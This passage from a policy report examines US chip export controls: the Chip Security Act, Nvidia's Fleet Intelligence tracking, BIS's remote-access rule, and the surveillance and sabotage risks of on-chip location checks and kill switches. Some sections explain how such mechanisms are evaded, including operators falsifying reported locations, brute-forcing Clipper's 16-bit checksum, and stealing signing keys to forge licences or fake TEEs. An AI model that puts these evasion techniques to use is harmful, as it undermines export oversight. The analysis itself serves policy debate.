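The second stage is the part of the Act most likely to affect cloud customers. Under the May 2025 bill, Commerce would have a year to study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. Within two more years, it would have to require any mechanism it found appropriate. Commerce could consider mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective it chose, so the study could cover what people compute as well as where.

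The July draft shows old and new wording together, and its renumbered list suggests that the drafters deleted both items. The June amendment mentions neither. It says that Commerce "may", rather than "shall", require the additional mechanisms, and it ties them mainly to enforcing export law. But Commerce could still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, so workload verification remains possible.

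The Senate text includes workload verification in the study. If negotiators kept that wording, the Act would not itself expose anyone's work, but it would require Commerce to examine whether to do so. How intrusive the result was would depend on the method, because an attested yes-or-no answer reveals far less than access to a customer's code.

None of the three versions forbids remote shutdown, so a ban would have to be added. The July draft and the June amendment specify only that they do not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The June amendment also preserves Commerce's other powers to enforce export law.

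A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, had agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, and the president had to sign it, before the Act could become law.

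Eastland's sources said the Act had changed very little in the negotiations. She described its requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests negotiators kept the choice of methods. If they also kept the June timetable and the president signed the bill in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to issue its final rule.

### What does Nvidia's software send, and who sees it?

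Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. In December 2025 it described its Fleet Intelligence service as optional and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which gave these companies a strong reason to join. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States.

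By then it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That may be fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported since 2023. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not set a deadline for installation or disclosed a penalty for refusing.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* explains what the program reads. It collects some facts once per machine and again if they change, including:

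- the serial number of each GPU
- the machine's name and its public and private internet addresses
- the versions of its operating system and GPU driver
- the size of its disks and how full they are
- the time it last started.

The program's regular measurements include power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and hardware errors. NVIDIA's (2026) description of the program also lists network use.

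Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machine and its condition, which would exclude prompts, training data and model weights. Some of the data could still identify people. A public internet address can show which company or internet provider a machine belongs to, and an operator who names machines after customers would send those names to Nvidia.

Operators view the data through a web page on Nvidia's cloud service. A separate Nvidia service runs the daily integrity check on GPUs' firmware and settings and returns a pass or fail. According to Nvidia's technical post, the company also collects anonymous fault data from all its users' machines to learn to predict failures.

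Operators can check what the program sends from their servers to Nvidia, because its source code is public and they can save and read a sample of its output. This helps protect against hidden collection, but operators can't use it to find out who at Nvidia looks at the data or what the company shares with others.

BIS is supposed to see less than Nvidia does, since Nvidia says the software would be used in inspections to confirm chips' identity and location. That description leaves open what happens to the other readings if officials ask for them.

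Those readings affect cloud customers' privacy because the machines run the customers' work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could recognise training from similar readings, and Fleet Intelligence monitors machines in what Nvidia calls near real time. Fleet Intelligence's records might therefore let someone work out when a customer was training a model, but they would identify the customer only if the operator supplied a name or the data contained one.

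The location data may also be unreliable. The program runs on a server that the operator controls, and its code is public, so a dishonest operator could change the address the program reports without failing the integrity check. Nvidia plans to inspect some sites after delivery, which would make sending false data riskier.

### Is the tracking feasible?

Chipmakers have called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia and AMD were still seeking changes to the Chip Security Act in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that executives also say compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers, and that trade groups warn it would give Chinese competitors more of the market.

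The Act's sponsors have answered these objections mainly in its text. The Act requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The June amendment requires Commerce to consult chipmakers and to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. It does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks. Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and existing export powers had not solved the problem of foreign competition. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

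According to Huizenga's original bill, tracking could also increase sales, because the United States could relax its controls and send larger shipments to friendly countries if officials could see that chips stayed where they were supposed to be. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants every chip that leaves the country to carry a tag so that officials can tell where it goes.

Tracking looks untested rather than infeasible. Auditors already count equipment, engineers have demonstrated a signal check on the H100, and Nvidia now requires some of its customers to install tracking software. But no one has published a false-alarm rate for location checks on a large number of chips.

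The sponsors addressed the objection partly by requiring less. A rule that accepts audits is certainly feasible, but the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to defeat audits. Commerce could prevent this by interpreting the word "reliable" strictly. If it instead accepted an annual inventory from every operator, the Act would be easy to obey but would probably catch few determined smugglers.

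### What must a cloud company find out about its customers?

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's rule on remote access has required a supplier to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

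A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A set of 760 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore affects much smaller customers than a threshold for the largest training runs would. The rule also counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work between two sites.

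To apply the rule, a data centre has to know who owns its customers, and so does whoever sells it chips. Information passes along the supply chain:

1. The cloud customer tells the data centre who owns and controls it.
2. The data centre tells its chip supplier what checks it has made and whether any customers are from restricted countries.
3. The supplier keeps these records to show that it did not know of a forbidden use.
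4. BIS sees the information if the supplier applies for a licence or if BIS investigates.

If a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The duty continues after delivery. An operator whose chips are already installed needs a licence before it starts renting more than the permitted amount to such a company. Operators that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

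Some of the questions go beyond ownership, because the rule also covers customers that use the chips to train models for companies in restricted countries or to supply models to them, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. So a data centre may have to ask an Indonesian customer to say who will receive its finished model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that, under export law, a supplier can "know" something just by being aware that it is highly probable. Cautious suppliers therefore have a reason to ask for more than the minimum.

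The rule also exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Anyone relying on this exemption must file a notice with BIS. Officials cannot tell from an invoice whether the chips are doing anything else, so they would need a way to verify the workload. Otherwise they have to trust the company or ask to see its work.

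A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States can receive them there without a licence if BIS receives the required monthly reports. These reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end-users, and the type and number of chips, but not what the chips compute. Malaysia plans to collect its own information. Its trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

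### Does BIS have the power to regulate rented computing?

The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

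BIS now says an existing rule has forbidden these rentals since October 2023. That rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this reading may surprise many companies, which had believed the rentals were legal.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed but the Senate has not, would remove much of the doubt. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Commerce's rules would then determine what customers had to reveal. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce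 it. The defence bill might settle the question first, because it includes another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, that also aims to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

### Who is exposed?

| Measure | Who gives information to whom | How often | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Operators, exporters and chipmakers to Commerce | Commerce would decide | Chip operators |
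| Fleet Intelligence | Operators to Nvidia, and chip identity and location to BIS in inspections | Near real time, with a daily integrity check | Chip operators, and cloud customers indirectly |
| Remote-access rule | Customers to data centres, data centres to suppliers, suppliers to BIS when necessary | Before a sale and when the use changes | Cloud customers and their owners |
| Remote Access Security Act | Customers or cloud providers to Commerce | Commerce would decide | Cloud customers |

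The Chip Security Act sets no minimum number of chips, so a university abroad that bought one server with eight exported GPUs could appear in Commerce's record alongside the largest cloud companies. But the record would show only who had the chips and where they were. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States.

The remote-access rule could affect many customers who have no connection with China, because a provider cannot identify Chinese subsidiaries without checking other customers' owners too. The provider could ignore anyone who rented far fewer than 760 H100s, but a Chinese company could split its rental among several front companies. A cautious provider would therefore check smaller customers, and it might keep identity documents for people who rent only a few chips.

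These measures pose the least risk to end users. None requires an AI company to store prompts or give them to a government, and none needs prompts to work. The Senate's study of workload verification could eventually change what officials learn about cloud customers. Officials would see prompts only if Commerce chose a method that inspected the content of inference, which the export controls do not need.

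## Could the mechanisms become tools of surveillance or sabotage?

The rules now in force require little information about end users. Opponents of on-chip mechanisms worry more about how the hardware could be used later or by someone else. A hacker might take over a function built for a regulator, or a government might start using a location check for other purposes. Foreign customers who suspect either might stop buying American chips.

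### Would a function built for a regulator let others in?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against remote off-switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber argued that good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut a system down. An off-switch creates such a weakness, because anyone who learns how to trigger it could use it against every chip that has one.

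Supporters of off-switches sometimes compare them to the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. Reber replied that the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. He compared a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber's argument is strong against remote shutdown, but he did not discuss a chip that signs a message to show its location. Transformer points out that location checks based on signal delay need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Reber also listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use Nvidia's chips, but supporters of the Chip Security Act say it covers only data-centre chips. A shutdown could still harm a hospital that rents those chips.

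The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, objects to location checks as well. It fears that hackers could use them to find chips in military and government systems, or to break in and disable the chips. Older chips might keep a flaw long after engineers had fixed it in new ones. The Center also objects to the Senate bill's study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, because it expects the study to lead to a kill switch.

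CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the Act by saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage the paper quotes says only that the Act does not require them.

### What went wrong with the Clipper chip?

Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but gave investigators a way to decrypt them. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, later explained how it worked. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the process had four steps:

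1. Two Clipper devices agreed on a temporary key to encrypt a call.
2. Each chip sent a short message meant for investigators. It contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the temporary key, and a 16-bit checksum, a number that the other chip used to detect fake messages.
3. An investigator who intercepted the call gave the serial number to two agencies. Each held one share of that chip's permanent key, and neither share was enough alone.
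4. The investigator combined the shares, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a valid message. In 1994 Blaze found that a user could bypass this check because the message's checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values. The user could try fake messages until the chip accepted one, which took about 28 minutes according to Blaze's draft paper. The user could then use Clipper's strong encryption without giving investigators a message that contained the key. At the same speed, defeating a 32-bit checksum would have taken about three and a half years.

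This flaw let users keep the government out, so the Center is wrong to write that it "allowed unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Blaze's draft said that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted traffic. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology quoted that sentence in its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*.

Clipper is therefore weak evidence that hackers will take over a government's backdoor, but better evidence that people with a reason to evade a mechanism will do so while everyone else still bears its risks. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. A database of users' keys would have attracted spies, and Clipper required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. AT&T's Clipper device cost more than $1,000, and no other company produced a full product.

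A component called Dual EC supports Nvidia's warning better. The National Security Agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to put it in some of its products, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Malicious code found in firewalls in 2015 indicated that hackers had learned to use Dual EC for their own spying. Investigators suspected the Chinese government of backing them.

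### How close are the chip proposals to a backdoor?

How much harm a thief could do depends on what the stolen key controls.

| Function | Key a thief might steal | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The government's copies of users' keys | Decrypt intercepted calls |
| Signed location answer | The chip's own key | Pose as the chip and hide that it has moved |
| Offline licence | The issuer's signing key | Write licences for smuggled chips |
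| Remote off-switch | The key that authorises a stop signal | Shut down chips that receive the signal |
| Firmware update | The chipmaker's signing key | Give chips new functions, if someone installs the update |

The key a chip uses to answer location checks can't decrypt anything the chip is working on. But if the chip also used that key to prove that it was running a protected workload, someone who stole the key could set up a fake trusted execution environment (TEE) and trick customers into sending their data to it. Using separate keys for the two jobs would prevent this.

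A location check also needs some new software, which could contain mistakes. But in a delay check, the chip only signs a random number, much as it already does for attestation. A hacker would probably find the list of chips and their locations more useful than the signing code. A foreign spy agency could use the list to find sensitive data centres. Officials could reduce this risk by recording only each chip's country and leaving out military sites.

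An offline licence comes closer to Reber's parking brake. CNAS (2024) compares it to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The issuer can't stop a chip immediately, but an attacker who blocked renewals could cause an outage later. An off-switch that responded to a signal would be worse, since the attacker could choose when the outage happened.

The most powerful key in the table, the one used to sign firmware, may already exist. Chipmakers sign the firmware for their own chips, so someone who stole a signing key could write an update that reported on workloads or stopped them. Rejecting location checks would not remove this risk. Owners can protect themselves by deciding when to install updates and by checking what they have installed.

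### Could a location check acquire new duties?

A government that introduces a mechanism to find smuggled chips could later use it to monitor workloads or block work it dislikes. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, likens on-chip mechanisms to the digital locks that stop people copying films. He notes that putting a mechanism in software or firmware would make it cheaper and allow "extendable" functions. Engineers could then fix mistakes more easily, but officials could also ask for new functions to be added.

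The technology industry trade group ITI already sees signs of this risk in the Chip Security Act. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI objects that a version of the bill raised the possibility of mandatory workload verification.

Monitoring powers have grown in other fields. In 1994 Congress required American telephone companies to build networks that police could tap with a court order, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers. Singapore's government said in 2020 that it would use its TraceTogether system only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

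Nvidia's own tracking has also become less voluntary. In August 2025 Reber defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" as an alternative to hardware controls. Fleet Intelligence began as such a feature, but foreign neoclouds can no longer easily refuse it.

These cases show that an official's promise about how a system will be used may not last, though public pressure can sometimes restore part of that promise. They don't establish that a location check would inevitably become a workload monitor.

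### What could physically prevent new duties?

The best technical protection is to build a mechanism that can't reach the information its owner wants to keep private. A circuit that answers location checks needs a key and a random number. If it had no connection to the memory that holds models and prompts, new software could not make it report them. A guarantee processor has no such barrier, so a software change could be enough to make it report the content of operations instead of just counting them.

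Designers could also build the location function into the chip so that it could not be changed after manufacture. This would prevent anyone from expanding what it does, but a flaw like the one in Clipper's checksum would be impossible to repair.

Even this would protect only one function, because the rest of the chip would still run firmware that the manufacturer could update. A government could demand a separate reporting function there. An owner could refuse the update, unless the government made it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a licence. A right to refuse therefore needs legal protection as well as a setting on the chip.

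Monitoring can also expand without any change to the hardware. Gloria Z points out that a verifier might use a processor's performance counters to check how much work the processor did, but that the CounterSEVeillance attacks have used such counters to uncover secrets. A regulator that kept detailed readings could analyse them in new ways years later. Collecting fewer readings, or deleting them after the check, would offer more protection than a promise not to misuse them.

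### Can a private filter still censor?

Gloria Z argues that governments can prevent misuse while preserving privacy. In her proposal, every prompt would pass through a safety filter inside a trusted execution environment. The filter would send suspicious prompts to a second private system, which would decide what to do with them. An auditor would check that the service was running the agreed code, without reading anyone's conversations. Users could prove they were old enough to use a service without revealing who they were.

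IFP shares her optimism, while thedavidsj doubts that anyone can identify the dangerous computations and keep the rest private. They are partly discussing different problems. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can limit who sees a prompt, but it can't make a filter better at recognising dangerous prompts.

A private filter could also censor people. A government could have it reject prompts about a protest or a banned book without any official reading the prompts. Auditors could detect a change to the program by comparing its fingerprint with that of the approved version. But if the filter was itself an AI model, they could not learn everything it rejected by reading its code and weights. They would have to test it with many sample prompts, and might still miss a blocked topic.

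The hardware also has to work. Gloria Z thinks physical attacks and other flaws currently make TEEs too vulnerable for use in a treaty, though she expects engineers to fix many of the problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists privacy for chip owners among the challenges researchers still have to solve. For now, TEEs could make filtering less intrusive where an AI company already scans prompts, but they are a poor reason to make other services start scanning.

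### Why did China question Nvidia?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

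CPO Magazine wrote that there was no public evidence for the accusation. American researchers have described how chips could enforce licences or report their location, but that doesn't show the H20 did either. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) nevertheless suggested that American chips might already have these functions, and presented the Chip Security Act as a possible abuse of state power.

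China's government had its own reasons to raise doubts about the H20. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Beijing has used American export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers. But even a buyer with no such motive would struggle to check Nvidia's denial, because outsiders can't inspect all of the chips' firmware and circuits.

### Have buyers turned to other suppliers?

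CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that customers may choose less capable chips if they think the American government can use the better ones against them. A supplier in Europe or Israel could then advertise its independence from Washington. CSIS compares this with doubts in Spain, Portugal and Switzerland about buying the American F-35 fighter, partly due to fears that the United States could control the aircraft through its software.

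ITI also reports growing concern among American allies about the security and privacy of US technology. It calls these concerns "unfounded" but says that some countries want to replace American software with open-source alternatives.

Evidence that tracking has reduced chipmakers' sales is much weaker. CSIS relies on comparisons rather than sales figures, and the three countries' views of the F-35 also depended on cost and a wish for independence. Six months after the summons, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Buyers in China have also paid a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips.

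These purchases show that distrust has not ended demand, though buyers had few alternatives. We can't infer from them how buyers would respond to compulsory tracking, because China's accusation was about functions that Nvidia said its chips didn't have. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will be a better test, especially if rival chips improve, but it will still be hard to separate the effect of tracking from the effects of price, performance and the export controls.

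### What would the safeguards leave to trust?

Researchers and policymakers have suggested several ways to prevent misuse of chip mechanisms. Each would make some abuses harder, but chip owners would still have to trust somebody.

| Safeguard | What it would help to stop | What owners would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Functions hidden in the plans or code | That the factory built the published design |
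| Independent audit | Mistakes and undeclared functions | The auditor, and any update since the audit |
| Fixed questions | Requests for information beyond what the parties agreed | Whoever can change the list |
| Several key holders | One party acting alone | That the holders are independent of each other |
| Legal limits | Open use of the data for other purposes | Future lawmakers, the courts and officials who act in secret |

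Open hardware, which the guarantee processor's designers favour, already exists on a small scale. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and says some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. These projects mostly involve small security components, which are far easier to examine than a whole AI chip.

Publishing the software helps only if people can check that a machine is running the published version. Gloria Z suggests using programs that anyone can rebuild from source and recording every release in a public log. The log would make it harder to send one customer a version that spied on them. For hardware, somebody would still have to inspect the factory or compare finished chips with the design.

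The choice of auditor also matters. CSIS wants NIST to review any chip-level controls before the government makes them compulsory. That might reassure American companies, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which would run the tracking scheme, and NIST defended Clipper in its 1994 statement. A foreign government would probably want to appoint its own auditor.

Limiting checks to a fixed list of questions, such as whether a chip is outside a restricted country, offers little protection if the regulator can change the list without the owner's agreement. Requiring that agreement would be safer but would slow urgent repairs.

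Clipper shows the weakness of dividing keys among holders on the same side. Neither agency could decrypt a call alone, but both held their shares for the US government. Keys for a treaty would need holders with opposing interests, such as the United States and China, even though each could then obstruct the other. Gloria Z similarly thinks it would probably be unacceptable for attestation under a treaty to rely only on chipmakers based in one country.

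Legal limits are most useful where owners can go to court. A law could require officials to delete location records after a set time, let them use the records only for export controls, and ban compulsory updates that add new functions. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act includes none of these limits. Even if Congress added them, a company in Malaysia might struggle to enforce them against an American agency.

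### How quickly should governments adopt them?

The warnings from Heim and colleagues about leaked data and authoritarian misuse are a reason to be cautious about requiring a mechanism before anyone has tested it. CSIS notes that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years, while the original Chip Security Act allowed 180 days. Rohlf adds that a mechanism would have to be almost perfect to be useful for long, because an adversary would have physical possession of the chip and could refuse to install fixes.

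Officials can cancel an audit requirement if it fails, but they can't easily remove a circuit from a million installed chips. It therefore makes sense to start with audits and simple location checks, and to leave out remote shutdown until independent researchers have tried to break it.

Blaze's account of what happened after Clipper also suggests that a government can overestimate its need for a mechanism. Officials had warned that strong encryption would defeat wiretaps. In the latest annual report that Blaze cites, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had adapted, often by getting the information from a computer before it was encrypted or after it was decrypted. Export officials have fewer alternatives once a chip is in China, but in countries that cooperate they can still question sellers, inspect data centres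 and trace payments.
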